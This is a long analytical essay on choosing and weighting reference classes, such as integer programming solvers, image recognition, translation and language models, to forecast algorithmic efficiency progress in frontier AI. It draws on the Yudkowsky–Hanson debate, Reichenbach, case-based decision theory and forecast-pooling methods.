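Yudkowsky and Hanson had an early version of this argument on a mailing list. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Yudkowsky (2005) argued that no past event was similar enough to the arrival of advanced AI to support an outside view, which he thought required something close to repeated draws from a single distribution. Hanson thought this requirement was far too strict, and proposed collecting past predictions of supposedly unprecedented events and counting how many came true and how long they took. Yudkowsky objected that Hanson could already guess what such a collection would show, and asked why the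 reference class shouldn't be predictions about technology instead.

*"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (Yudkowsky, 2010) compares three reference classes for an AI-driven transformation. A contributor to the forum LessWrong called taw had grouped belief in such a transformation with other beliefs in the coming of a new world, and gave that class a success rate of 0%. Hanson's class was the few occasions when growth had sped up sharply. By his figures, animal brains doubled in size every 34 million years, the population of human hunters doubled every 230,000 years, and that of farmers every 860 years. The industrial economy now doubles about every 15 years, and Hanson expected the next period of growth to have a doubling time of weeks. Yudkowsky said that if he had to pick a class, he would choose basic changes in how complex designs arise. Its two earlier members are the origin of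 life and the appearance of human designers alongside evolution, and it suggests that anyone who expects little change will look far too cautious.

Whatever happens, one of the three can say afterwards that it resembled the invention of farming, the origin of life or a failed prophecy. But nobody can use that resemblance beforehand to decide between the forecasts, which is why Yudkowsky disliked arguing over reference classes.

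Yudkowsky (2013) restated and extended the complaint in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He argued that people who disagree about causes can break each proposed cause into parts and check them against evidence, but he did not know what two people with different reference classes should do next. He took the variety of supposedly obvious classes as a sign that everyone was extrapolating across too wide a gap. He also thought that forecasts from a single class were too precise. Hanson's figures illustrate the point. The speed-ups between his successive periods of growth are about 150-fold, 270-fold and 57-fold. Dividing the present doubling time of 15 years by each of these gives new doubling times of about 5, 3 and 14 weeks, whereas Hanson's 2008 forecast was a week to a month.

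Yudkowsky's other addition matters more for algorithmic progress. He pointed out that historical growth curves with different shapes are all true at once, so they are facts about how growth depends on conditions, not rival estimates of one universal curve. Likewise, the 40-month halving time for integer programming and the 9-month one for image recognition conflict only when a forecaster treats each as an estimate of the rate for frontier AI.

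### Hanson's defence of the outside view

One of Hanson's two main replies was that people who know a subject well nearly always find reasons why the current case is exceptional, partly because such reasons display their knowledge. In the late 1990s, for example, investors said the old rules did not apply to internet companies. He therefore recommended a "wary open mind" towards claims that the next great change would be an exception too. This argument is a reason to demand more evidence from anyone who rejects a reference class, but it doesn't help when both sides accept the outside view and choose different classes.

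Hanson's other reply does offer a way to rank classes. He argued that new concepts are easy to invent, but that it is hard to tell whether they are useful in situations nobody has observed. Forecasters should therefore rely on concepts that have already proved useful on familiar problems. Muehlhauser (2013), in *Model Combination and Adjustment*, quotes him as preferring categories that a substantial intellectual community has found useful for related problems. In a comment on *Whence Your Abstractions*, a post from the debate, Hanson said that his own categories came from the economic literature on growth and were not an arbitrary list of events. His later essay *Vet Abstractions* suggests testing a concept by, for example, checking claims made with it against examples or comparing its results with those of related concepts.

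Yudkowsky's answer drew on the economist Robert Lucas's critique that a well-measured regularity can fail when the conditions behind it change. Economists had observed a stable trade-off between unemployment and inflation, but it shifted in the 1970s when the US central bank tried to exploit it, because employers and workers changed their expectations. Yudkowsky applied this to Moore's law. If human engineers double the speed of computers every 18 months and then start running on those computers, the next doubling takes 18 months, the one after it 9, then 4.5, and speed becomes infinite after 36 months. He didn't believe that number, but he thought the example showed that faster engineers would break the old trend.

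A halving time is open to the same criticism, since it measures progress per calendar month without accounting for how many people were working or how fast. Yet it does well by Hanson's standard, because researchers have used it, or an equivalent yearly rate, on solvers, games and neural networks, and have found many of its faults. Hanson's rule therefore favours measured halving times over loose comparisons with the origin of life. But halving times are equally well tested in fields with very different rates, so the rule doesn't determine whether to use the one for solvers or the one for image recognition.

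### The reference class problem

John Venn discussed a general version of this difficulty in 1866, and Hans Reichenbach later named it the "reference class problem". Any case belongs to many classes, the outcome may have a different frequency in each, and the frequencies don't identify the right class to use.

*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) illustrates the problem with a rodeo that 1,000 people attended and only 10 paid to enter. Nine of the 10 Boy Scouts there paid, as did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian Boy Scout. The probability that he paid is 1% based on the whole crowd, 90% based on the Scouts, and 67% based on the Canadians.

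Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. This rules out the crowd, because Scouts and Canadians are smaller groups within it. It doesn't settle the choice between Scouts and Canadians, since neither group contains the other. Reichenbach thought the only remedy in such cases was to collect more data about the overlap between the two groups, but Alfred is the only person in both.

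In this example, we can settle the question by using all the figures together. Nine Scouts and two Canadians paid, which makes eleven, but only ten people paid in total. At least one payer must have been both a Scout and a Canadian, so Alfred paid. No single class gives that answer. Most cases lack such a constraint, but the example shows that we can lose information by choosing one class instead of using several together.

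Frontier AI's position is much like Alfred's. It belongs both to the class of software that companies improve for profit, such as commercial solvers, and to the class of trained neural networks, such as image classifiers. Neither class contains the other, and their overlap consists largely of the systems whose progress the forecaster wants to predict.

Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the problem arises for most other accounts of probability as well as for the view that probabilities are frequencies. His partial solution is to treat every probability as conditional on something. A 40-month halving time given that frontier AI progresses like integer programming then doesn't contradict a 9-month one given that it progresses like image recognition. But a forecaster still has to decide which condition to rely on, and Hájek accepts that this practical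 problem remains.

### Solvers against game-playing systems

Suppose two forecasters, Ana and Ben, want to know how much algorithmic progress will reduce the compute needed for a fixed result over the next five years. Ana chooses integer programming solvers as her reference class because they have a long, well-controlled record and companies have paid for improvements throughout. The compute these solvers need has recently halved every 40 months, which implies a 2.8-fold reduction over five years.

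Ben chooses game-playing systems. Like language models, the best Go programs are large trained neural networks built by leading AI laboratories. He thinks this resemblance matters more than the length of the solver record. At the 4-month halving time for neural Go programs, the compute required would fall about 33,000-fold. A result that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP on Ana's forecast and 3 × 10²¹ on Ben's.

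Ana replies that Ben's figure covers a single year, and that if he wants game-playing systems, he should use chess, which has a record of several decades and a halving time of 24 to 48 months. Ben answers that chess programs of that period mostly relied on hand-written search procedures. He adds that if Ana insists on long records, she should include the earlier decades of integer programming, when the halving time was 13 months.

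| Class | Halving time | Reduction over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Integer programming since 2001 | 40 months | 2.8× |
| Neural-network Go programs | 4 months | about 33,000× |
| Chess programs | 24–48 months | 2.4–5.7× |
| Integer programming, earlier record | 13 months | about 25× |

After one exchange, Ana's preferred example of a game-playing system gives nearly the same result as her solvers, while Ben's preferred period for solvers gives a reduction nine times larger than hers. They disagree about which feature of an analogue matters most, rather than about solvers versus games. Ana thinks it is a long record, and Ben thinks it is the training of a neural network. Neither can support that belief by citing another halving time.

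### Are the past cases similar enough?

Yudkowsky's condition for a sound outside view is that the new case should differ from the past cases no more than they differ from each other. He compares it to drawing another ball from a barrel that has already produced many similar balls. A student's next essay meets this condition when compared with their last few.

Solvers and chess programs together fail this test as a reference class for frontier AI. People write the procedures that both use to search through possibilities, whereas a language model acquires its abilities through training, so it has less in common with either than they have with each other.

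Image recognition, machine translation and older language models come closer to passing. All of them use trained neural networks, and in some respects a modern language model resembles an early translation system more than that system resembles an image classifier. But the differences in scale are still large, and three fields that share some of the same inventions are a very small sample. In 2005, Yudkowsky described a proper outside view as looking up the last dozen attempts at nearly the same thing.

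A forecaster can also pass the test by widening the class. If it contains linear programming, chess, image recognition and translation, its members differ so much that frontier AI no longer stands out. But the class then has no typical rate. Its slowest well-measured member implies a 1.8-fold reduction over five years, while image recognition, at the faster of its two published rates, implies a reduction of about 100-fold.

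Hanson would probably find the condition too demanding. In 2005 he suggested including dissimilar cases and using a regression to adjust for their characteristics. Kahneman and Tversky also allowed loose classes, as in their example of Britain's transport market. But a regression needs many more cases than characteristics. There are only about six fields here, so a regression on four characteristics (the length of the record, the use of neural networks, commercial funding and the period studied) could fit almost any pattern of rates.

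### Do the same causes operate?

Muehlhauser, then head of MIRI, argued that an outside view works best when the past cases resemble the new one in causal structure, and not only on the surface. His example of failure is the speed of individual computer processors, which rose for decades and then stalled around 2004. A forecaster who knew how chips lose heat would have had reason to expect the stall, even though the long trend had survived several changes of technology.

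Readers of the post asked whether anyone had predicted this, and a researcher working for Muehlhauser investigated. Engineers had understood the physical problem for years, and industry reports warned of a barrier between 2003 and 2005. But the researcher found nobody who had firmly predicted a halt, and the industry's published speed targets remained far too high until 2007. Engineers knew what the obstacle was but didn't know whether they would find a way around it.

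By this test, image recognition and older language models are the best analogues. Researchers in both fields improve network designs, training methods and data, and they test their ideas by training models. Neural Go and Dota programs also qualify, but their records are too short to use. Solver developers instead refine hand-written methods and check them on collections of problems. Ben's argument about causes is therefore stronger, but it supports using image recognition rather than Go. At the faster published rate, a doubling every 9 months, his forecast falls from 33,000-fold to about 100-fold.

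Even when a field's past progress had the right causes, it is a good guide only while those causes stay the same. Progress in image recognition between 2012 and 2022 came from human researchers whose numbers and computing budgets were growing. If that growth slows, or if AI systems do more of the research, the Lucas critique applies, and the past rate of progress may no longer be a good guide.

### Choosing the class before seeing the answer

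Ana and Ben both knew the halving times before they chose their fields. Yudkowsky warned in 2005 that people who already have an answer in mind will find the cases that support it more relevant. The obvious remedy is to write down a rule for choosing the reference class before looking at the rates.

Few of the algorithm fields can pass such a test now, because anyone who knows enough to write a sensible rule has probably seen the famous results. Sherry and Thompson's survey comes closest, since they took their algorithm families from textbooks regardless of how fast each had improved. Grace also chose her six areas in 2013, years before anyone published a halving time for language models, so she can't have selected them to match that figure.

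A fixed rule still leaves other choices open. Over five years, Sherry and Thompson's median rate implies a 3.4-fold reduction for inputs of a billion items but only a 1.3-fold reduction for inputs of a thousand. A forecaster who committed to the survey in advance but chose the input size afterwards would keep much of the freedom the rule was meant to remove.

### Scoring classes on past forecasts

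The most direct test of a reference class is whether it would have given good forecasts in the past. Roth and Tolbert show how this can work when there are many predictions to check. Suppose two statistical models predict which patients will return to hospital. Both are right on average for every group anyone has examined, but they often disagree about individuals. The analyst can group together the patients to whom one model gives a clearly higher risk than the other. The share of that group who return cannot match both models' predictions, so at least one model must be wrong there, and the analyst can correct it.

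The method needs enough cases in the disputed group to measure an average. Roth and Tolbert say it cannot determine the right class for a single individual, and forecasting frontier AI is much closer to that single case. Forecasters can still calculate what some simple rules would have predicted in other fields.

Even a field's own record can be a very bad guide to its future. In 1995, the time needed to solve linear programs had been halving about every 8 months for seven years, and that history would have seemed an ideal reference class for the field. Applied to the 19 years from 2001 to 2020, that rate predicts an improvement of about 380 million-fold, but Koch and colleagues measured 9-fold.

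A different pairing gives a much better forecast. The 13-month halving time from the earlier integer programming record implies that image recognition would improve about 90-fold between 2012 and 2019. Hernandez and Brown measured a 44-fold improvement. The chess range implies only 3- to 11-fold. The solver record is therefore the closer match here, although image classifiers have little in common with either solvers or chess programs. One success and one failure are far too few to rank the fields, and both calculations benefit from hindsight, since nobody recorded these forecasts at the time.

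### Using several outside views

None of the tests singles out one field. Muehlhauser proposed combining several reference classes instead of looking for a single one, giving more weight to those that seem more relevant. People do this when they choose a restaurant in a strange city by considering online reviews, a friend's opinion and their own tastes. He would then let a careful forecaster adjust for specific knowledge that the classes leave out.

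He also recommended saying "an outside view" instead of "the outside view". The definite article suggests that only one class is legitimate, which encourages overconfidence and tends to end the discussion. If Ana says that solvers provide "an outside view", Ben can ask how much weight it deserves.

Muehlhauser deliberately wrote of "combining" models rather than "averaging" them. The discussion under his post explains the difference using a paper by Monteith and colleagues (2011). Standard Bayesian model averaging assumes that exactly one of the candidate models is correct, so as data accumulate it puts nearly all the weight on the closest one. If the truth is a mixture, a method that considers combinations of models can do better, and it did in their tests. For algorithmic progress, Bayesian model averaging would assume that frontier AI resembles a single field, while combination allows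 it to resemble image recognition in some ways and solvers in others.

Kokotajlo's 2019 review had encouraged greater use of comparison classes. In 2021 he went further than Muehlhauser and advised people to stop saying "outside view". He had heard the term applied to extrapolating trends, deferring to experts, correcting for bias and dismissing ideas that sound strange, and he roughly estimated that only a fifth of uses involved a reference class. The experiments that gave the outside view its credibility had tested reference classes, and he thought people were giving other methods the same credibility without the same evidence. He suggested naming the specific method instead. By his definitions, applying the solver rate to frontier AI is an analogy, which is held to lower standards than a reference class, and projecting language models' own 8-month halving time is trend extrapolation.

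Critics of his advice replied that the term was still useful and that dropping "the" would be enough. More precise names would at least stop Ana from claiming that experiments on student essays support her choice of solvers.

A deeper objection is that choosing the classes and their weights itself requires an inside view. In the comments on the 2010 post, Yudkowsky argued that people search for a class that supports a conclusion they have already reached, and that calling the result an "outside view" then hides the reasoning behind the choice. Using several classes doesn't remove this problem, because the forecaster must still judge how relevant each one is. Fixing the list of classes and the rule for weighting them before calculating anything can reduce this bias, but the rule will still reflect the forecaster's beliefs about what drives progress.

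Combining classes does make those beliefs affect the forecast less. Suppose Ana and Ben agree to average the yearly rates for recent integer programming and neural Go, even though the Go figure is weak. If Ana gives Go a weight of 10% and Ben gives it 30%, Ana predicts a five-year reduction of about 7-fold and Ben predicts about 47-fold. Their forecasts still differ by a factor of more than six, compared with nearly 12,000 when each relied on a single field.

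## Weighting fields by their similarity to frontier AI

Ana and Ben chose their weights for the Go record by feel. Similarity weighting is a procedure for setting such weights. A forecaster lists the features that might affect the pace of algorithmic progress, scores each field by how closely it matches frontier AI on them, and averages the fields' rates in proportion to the scores. If s(i) is the similarity score of field i and g(i) is its rate of progress, the formula is:

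forecast = Σ s(i) g(i) / Σ s(i)

Each field's similarity weight is its score divided by the sum of all the scores, so the weights add up to one. Only the ratios between scores matter, so scores of 1, 2 and 5 give the same forecast as scores of 10, 20 and 50.

### From features to a forecast

Suppose a forecaster uses four fields: algorithms in general, with Sherry and Thompson's median halving time of 34 months; image recognition, at 9 months; machine translation, at 5 months, the midpoint of Hernandez and Brown's two figures; and older language models, at 8 months. The forecaster compares them with frontier AI on five features:

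- whether the method learns from data or computes an exact answer
- whether the compute available is growing quickly
- whether performance is still far from a known limit
- whether companies profit from improvements
- whether researchers share a benchmark

The forecaster might decide that older language models match frontier AI on all five features. Image recognition and translation match on four, but both have a visible ceiling, because image recognition accuracy cannot exceed 100% and translation tests compare a system's output with human translations. Algorithms in general match only on growing compute and commercial reward.

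One way to turn these judgments into scores is to give each feature an importance and add up the importances of the features on which a field differs from frontier AI. The square root of that sum is the field's distance from frontier AI, and the field's similarity score is e^(−distance). For example, if every feature has an importance of 0.84 (chosen to give round scores), a field with one mismatch has a distance of √0.84 ≈ 0.92 and a score of 0.40. A field with three mismatches has a distance of √2.52 ≈ 1.59 and a score of 0.20.

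| Field | Mismatches | Similarity score | Weight | Doublings of efficiency per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms in general | 3 | 0.20 | 0.1 | 0.35 |
| Image recognition | 1 | 0.40 | 0.2 | 1.33 |
| Translation | 1 | 0.40 | 0.2 | 2.40 |
| Older language models | 0 | 1.00 | 0.5 | 1.50 |

The last column is 12 divided by the halving time in months. The weighted average is 0.035 + 0.267 + 0.480 + 0.750 = 1.53 doublings a year, or a halving time of 7.8 months.

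### Case-based decision theory

The formula comes from case-based decision theory, which the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler introduced in 1995. The theory describes how people can make decisions when they have past cases to learn from but no list of possible outcomes and probabilities. They judge an option by how well it turned out before and give more weight to cases that resemble the present one.

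Gilboa, Lieberman and Schmeidler (2006), in *Empirical Similarity*, applied the idea to predicting numbers, such as the price of a house or next year's inflation. They proved that anyone whose judgments satisfy four conditions must favour predictions close to a similarity-weighted average. The most important condition is that if one set of cases makes prediction A more likely than prediction B, and a second set does too, then A must also be more likely given both sets together.

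The formula gives an ordinary average if every case has the same score. If only cases identical to the new one have a score above zero, it gives the average of the narrowest possible reference class, much as Reichenbach recommended. Scores between these extremes let a forecaster use less similar cases when there are few or no identical ones.

The condition about combining evidence fails when several cases together show a pattern that no single case shows. Gilboa and colleagues give the example of a quantity that has taken the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 in successive periods. Most people would predict 6 next, but a weighted average of past values can never exceed 5. Averaging rates of progress avoids the simplest form of this problem, because a steady trend has a constant rate. But the forecast still has to fall between the slowest and fastest fields, so no set of weights on the four fields above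 can produce a halving time shorter than 5 months or longer than 34. A forecaster who expects AI systems to accelerate research beyond anything in the historical record has to adjust for that separately.

### How sensitive the forecast is to the weights

Different weights on the same four fields can produce very similar or very different forecasts.

| Weights (algorithms, images, translation, language models) | Doublings per year | Halving time | Reduction in compute over five years |
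|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.40 | 8.6 months | about 130× |
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.5 | 1.53 | 7.8 months | about 200× |
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.77 | 15.6 months | about 14× |

Doubling the weight on language models, from 0.25 to 0.5, changes the halving time by less than a month because language models improved at close to the average rate of the four fields. Putting most of the weight on algorithms in general nearly doubles the halving time.

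Moving a weight of 0.1 from one field to another changes the forecast by a tenth of the difference between their rates. Starting from equal weights, moving 0.1 from image recognition to language models shortens the halving time from 8.6 to 8.5 months, while moving 0.1 from translation to algorithms in general lengthens it to 10.1 months. Whether forecasters favour image recognition or language modelling therefore has little effect on the result, but they need to weight the slowest and fastest fields carefully.

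The forecast also becomes slow only if a slow field gets a large weight, because fields with high rates dominate an average of rates. If the other three fields share the remaining weight equally, the halving time reaches 12 months when algorithms in general have a weight of 0.53, and 24 months when they have a weight of 0.89. With equal weights, averaging the halving times instead of the rates would give 14 months.

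The translation figure rests on only two short comparisons but has a large effect on the estimate. Leaving translation out and weighting the other three fields equally lengthens the halving time from 8.6 to 11.3 months. Because the formula has only one score for each field, that score should reflect both the field's similarity to frontier AI and how well researchers have measured its rate. A forecaster who scores similarity alone will give a one-year record as much influence as a ten-year record from an equally similar field.

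### Which features affect the pace of progress

The five features in the example are plausible, but the historical record gives only limited support for each.

Learning from data seems important because the three neural network fields all improved much faster than algorithms in general. But hand-written integer programming solvers improved faster in Bixby's data than image recognition did in Hernandez and Brown's.

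Commercial reward cannot explain much by itself either. Companies sold integer programming solvers throughout the period when progress slowed to about a third of its earlier pace. The amount of research that the reward pays for may matter more.

A shared benchmark gives researchers a common target and makes it easier to see which ideas work, but it may help more with measuring progress than with speeding it up. SAT solvers have regular contests and were still among the slowest-improving fields in Grace's data.

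The evidence for distance from a limit is better. Algorithms for optimal binary search trees stopped improving after 1971, when there was little left to gain. Frontier AI's distance from its limit is harder to judge. Eth and Davidson, in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), see no good reason to expect the limit to lie just above the first AI systems able to do all AI research. They point out that people are probably not the most intelligent beings possible, and that training such systems will probably take far more computation than a human brain uses by adulthood.

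Growth in compute could also drive algorithmic progress through a clear mechanism, since larger training runs let researchers discover methods that only help at the new scale. Eth and Davidson suggest that researchers may have been finding the easiest improvements at each new scale, in which case progress would slow if compute stopped growing. Evidence from language models supports this, since efficiency grew only about half as fast for training runs of a fixed size. A forecaster might therefore give compute growth more weight than a shared benchmark, although that evidence comes from a single field.

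### Estimating the weights from data

Gilboa and colleagues proposed learning the importance of each feature from past cases instead of relying on judgment. Their method predicts each case from those before it and chooses the importances whose predictions best match what happened. If a feature's estimated importance is zero, the forecaster can ignore it. Lieberman (2010) proved in *Asymptotic Theory for Empirical Similarity Models* that, under certain conditions, the estimates approach the true values as the number of cases grows.

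With only a few cases, there may be no single best answer. In *Second-Order Induction*, Argenziano and Gilboa (2018) studied a version of the method that predicts each case from all the others. In one of their examples, with 12 cases and two features, using either feature alone fits the data equally well, and better than using both or neither. But for one type of case, the predicted probability of the outcome is about 80% using one feature and about 20% using the other.

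They proved that such ties become almost certain if the number of cases stays fixed while the number of possible features grows. They contrast car theft with revolutions. An insurer has records of many similar cars and a short list of relevant features, so different analysts should reach similar conclusions. Historians have a small, fixed number of revolutions and can always think of another feature that might have mattered, so two historians can reason equally well from the same cases and still disagree.

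Algorithmic progress is closer to the second situation. The same test is easy to run on the four fields in the example. Predicting a field's rate from the others with equal weights gives 1.42 doublings a year for image recognition (the actual rate was 1.33), 1.06 for translation (2.40) and 1.36 for language models (1.50). If only fields that learn from data count as similar, the three predictions become 1.95, 1.42 and 1.87. The total squared error falls by 18%, which seems to show that learning from data matters.

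Any other feature that separates algorithms in general from the three neural network fields would reduce the error by the same amount. For example, the neural network records are all short and all date from after 2010. With only four fields, a forecaster cannot tell whether progress was fast in the neural network fields because the methods learned from data, because the period was recent, or because short records tend to capture bursts of progress. If short records exaggerate the rate, the forecaster should expect frontier AI to progress more slowly than the neural network fields suggest.

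### Arguing over weights instead of fields

Since the data cannot determine the weights, people who disagreed about which field to use can still disagree about how much weight each one deserves. *Analogy Expertise and Experience* describes a similar objection that legal theorists make to reasoning from precedent, and associates it with Larry Alexander, Richard Posner and Ronald Dworkin. A green hat resembles a green truck in colour but differs from it in most other ways, so nobody can say how similar they are without first deciding which features matter. Likewise, Ana believes a long record matters most and Ben believes neural networks do, so they would assign different importance to those features and their original disagreement would remain.

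This objection is correct about where the weights come from, but weighting still narrows the disagreement, as it did for Ana and Ben. A forecaster who used only translation would predict a reduction of about 4,100-fold over five years, while one who used only algorithms in general would predict 3.4-fold, a difference of a factor of about 1,200. The two unequal sets of weights in the example reflect very different views about algorithms in general, yet their forecasts differ by a factor of 14. The forecasters can also see that they disagree mainly about one weight, and discuss the reasons for it.

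### Tests of similarity-based forecasting

In *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2004) tested whether people forecast better when they list analogies and rate their similarity. They disguised eight real conflicts where necessary and asked experts to predict the decisions made in them. In one, a country threatened to bomb its upstream neighbour's new dam. In another, nurses threatened more strikes over pay. Each conflict had three to six possible outcomes.

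Some experts simply gave a prediction. Others described as many similar conflicts as they could, rated the similarity of each from 0 to 10 and matched its outcome to one of the options. Green and Armstrong then applied a fixed rule, using the outcome of the analogy each expert had rated most similar as that expert's forecast. These forecasts were correct 46% of the time, compared with 32% for unaided judgment and 28% for chance. The results are averaged across the eight conflicts and come from 97 forecasts with analogies and 106 without. The version they published in 2007 reports the same accuracy figures for the two methods.

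The fixed rule helped because experts often ignored their own evidence. In 22 cases, an expert's prediction contradicted the analogies they had just listed. Those predictions were correct 25% of the time, while the rule would have been correct 45% of the time. Forecasts were also correct more often when experts thought of at least two analogies (56%) than when they thought of only one (38%). Since the rule used only the closest analogy, the extra ones did not improve the forecast directly. Experts who could recall several cases may have known more, or may have been more likely to find a close match.

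The study has some weaknesses. Green and Armstrong did not assign experts to the two methods at random, and fewer people were willing to do the longer task. It covered only eight conflicts, and the advantage of using analogies varied widely between them. Analogies raised accuracy from 50% to 92% in the water dispute but lowered it from 73% to 57% in the nurses' dispute. *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, Green's thesis, reports that simulated interactions, in which people acted out the roles of the parties, were correct 62% of the time, compared with 45% for structured analogies.

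Two other tests involved numerical outcomes, which are closer to forecasting a rate of progress. Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012), in *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, studied private-equity investment decisions and found that a reference class worked better than a few analogies the decision-maker already knew. They also found that a method combining a reference class with similarity ratings forecast film revenues better than regression models did. In McKinsey's *How to take the ‘outside view’*, Lovallo explains that the ratings compared each film with a reference class of 40 others, based only on a poster and a description of one or two lines. Even quick, superficial judgments of similarity can apparently be useful when there are many cases.

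Company earnings provide a much larger test. *Forecasting Earnings Using k Nearest Neighbor Matching* (2021) describes a method that finds the companies most similar to a given one and extrapolates from their trends. In data from 1978 to 2018, the method's average error for forecasts one year ahead was about 27% smaller than a popular regression model's.

These results support giving similar cases more weight in general, but they provide much less support for doing so with only four fields and no past forecasts that could be used to identify bad similarity judgments.

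### How Eth and Davidson reached six months

Eth and Davidson, for example, weighed these fields to find out how fast AI software is improving, as part of estimating whether AI systems that do AI research could accelerate progress. They reviewed evidence from image recognition, translation, game-playing, language models and algorithms in general.

They gave language models the most weight because they thought that AI systems able to automate research would probably be built on language models, and because the language model estimate used much more data than the others. The second reason concerns the quality of the evidence rather than similarity, and the basic formula doesn't account for it. They also noted that the language model rate was the median of the five categories, slower than translation and games but faster than the other two.

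Eth and Davidson based their final number entirely on estimates for language models. They started with Ho and colleagues' 8-month halving time for training, which they considered conservative because it excludes improvements made after pre-training. The second estimate, an informal one, was that the cost of running a language model of fixed ability had halved about every 3.6 months since November 2021. They rounded this to 4 months and considered it too fast, because falling prices also reflect cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. They split the difference between 8 and 4 and adopted a halving time of about 6 months for both training and running models.

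The other fields served mainly as a check that this figure was reasonable. A 6-month halving time means 2 doublings a year, and among the four halving times in the earlier example, only translation's is faster than that. To produce the 6-month figure from those four, similarity weighting would have to give translation a weight of 0.56, even if language models received all the rest. Eth and Davidson instead went from 8 months to 6 by judging what the two language model estimates leave out or wrongly include.

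They also suggested using algorithms in general as a guide to what might happen if AI research moved to a very different approach. A field's similarity to frontier AI therefore depends on which future the forecaster has in mind. Forecasters have good reason to give algorithms in general little weight if they expect language models to remain dominant, but less reason to favour the language model record if they expect a new approach to take over.

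### Equal weights and the forecast combination puzzle

Economists have often found that a simple average of forecasts is more accurate than a combination with weights estimated from past performance. They call this the forecast combination puzzle, because in theory the estimated weights should do better.

Errors in estimated weights are a common explanation for why equal weights can do better. Suppose two unbiased forecasts have independent errors, with variances of 1 and 1.5. The best weight on the more accurate forecast is 1.5 / (1 + 1.5) = 0.6, which gives the combination an error variance of 0.600. Equal weights give 0.625, so a better weight can reduce the variance by at most 4%. Any other weight w increases the variance above 0.600 by 2.5 × (w − 0.6)². An estimated weight therefore does worse than equal weights, on average, if its typical error is greater than 0.1. If the forecast errors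 follow a normal distribution, it takes about 23 past results from each source to estimate the weight that accurately.

Green and Armstrong's study includes a small comparison of equal and similarity-based weighting. After testing their main rule, they combined all 210 analogies that had similarity ratings. Counting every analogy equally gave the right outcome 40% of the time, and three rules based on the similarity ratings did no better, at 39% or 40%. Using only each expert's closest analogy was right 46% of the time. These rules chose between fixed outcomes, so errors could not cancel out as they can when rates are averaged.

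Equal weights are a sensible starting point for algorithmic progress, since there are no past forecasts to use for estimating better weights. Choosing the fields still takes judgment, because the result depends on which ones are included. Adding integer programming since 2001, at 40 months, and chess, at the middle of its 24-to-48-month range, raises the equally weighted forecast from 8.6 to 11.6 months. Splitting image recognition into separate benchmarks would pull the forecast towards the image recognition rate without adding a new field.

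### Fields that share inventions

Fields that share inventions do not provide independent evidence. Translation and language models share the Transformer, which also uses residual connections, a way of passing information around layers of a network that researchers developed for image classifiers. If the rates of progress in three fields have a pairwise correlation of 0.6, together they provide about as much information about a common average as 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.6) ≈ 1.4 independent fields.

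One response is to group related fields before weighting them. In the four-field example, the neural network fields average 1.74 doublings a year. If they count as one group, with the same weight as algorithms in general, the forecast becomes 1.05 doublings a year, or a halving time of 11.4 months.

Grouping related fields can also give them too little weight. Translation and language models overlap because both use the Transformer, but frontier AI uses it too, which makes both fields relevant to the forecast. A forecaster therefore has reason to give the group more weight than algorithms in general. If the group receives three quarters of the weight, the halving time returns to 8.6 months, the same as with four equal weights. The agreement among the group's members should still add little confidence to that figure, because much of that agreement comes from the Transformer.

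## Pooling the rates: averages, mixtures and multi-level models

Similarity weights determine how much each field counts, but a forecaster still has to decide what to average. Suppose one field has a halving time of 4 months and another has a halving time of 36 months, and each gets a weight of one half.

| Quantity averaged | Average | Equivalent halving time | Reduction in compute over five years |
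|---|---|---|---|
| Halving time | 20 months | 20 months | 8× |
| Logarithm of halving time | ln 12 | 12 months | 32× |
| Rate of progress | 1.16 a year | 7.2 months | about 320× |
| Yearly factor | 4.6× | 5.4 months | about 2,100× |

All four rows use the same data and the same weights. They differ because each average answers a different question.

Averaging the rates gives the expected number of doublings in a fixed period. Efficiency doubles three times a year in the first field and once every three years in the second, so the average is 1.67 doublings a year. This is also the right average if progress will run at each pace half the time. Averaging the halving times gives the expected wait for the next halving. A company that can't afford a project until its compute cost halves, and thinks the two fields are equally good guides, should expect to wait 20 months, the average of 4 and 36.

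Averaging the yearly factors gives the expected efficiency after one year. The implied halving time depends on the length of the forecast, because the faster field makes up more of the average as time passes. Over five years the two fields imply gains of about 33,000-fold and 3.2-fold. Their average is about 16,000-fold, which corresponds to a halving time of 4.3 months. A forecaster could instead average the compute still required for a fixed result, which after five years would be either 0.003% or 31% of today's. That average is 16%, which corresponds to a halving time of 22.5 months. Two people with the same beliefs can therefore report halving times that differ fivefold if one estimates expected efficiency and the other budgets for expected compute.

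Averaging the logarithms gives the same answer, 12 months, whether the forecaster starts from halving times or from rates. It suits proportional errors, where the true figure is as likely to be double the estimate as half of it.

Each of these averages loses the information that the forecaster expects a halving time near either 4 or 36 months and has no particular reason to expect 12. Combining whole probability distributions can preserve that information, and the forecaster can then calculate whichever average a question requires.

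### Linear and logarithmic pools

A linear pool is a weighted average of probabilities. If F(i) is the probability that field i gives to a halving time below some value, and w(i) is the field's weight, the pooled probability is:

F = Σ w(i) F(i)

A logarithmic pool multiplies the probability densities instead, after raising each one to the power of its weight, and rescales the result so that the total probability is one:

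f ∝ Π f(i)^w(i)

The two pools treat disagreement very differently. Suppose the logarithm of each halving time in the example has a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.3. Each field's 95% interval then runs from about 0.56 to 1.8 times its central figure. The linear pool has two peaks, one at 4 months and one at 36. If m(i) and s(i) are the mean and standard deviation of the logarithm for field i, and m is the weighted average of the means, the pool's variance is:

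Σ w(i) s(i)² + Σ w(i) (m(i) − m)²

The first term is the average measurement error (0.09 here) and the second is the disagreement between the fields (1.21), which accounts for almost all the uncertainty.

The logarithmic pool has a single peak at 12 months and a standard deviation of 0.3, the same as each field alone. Its variance is 1 / Σ(w(i)/s(i)²), which doesn't depend on how far apart the fields are. It puts 95% of the probability between 6.7 and 21.6 months, where the linear pool puts about 4%.

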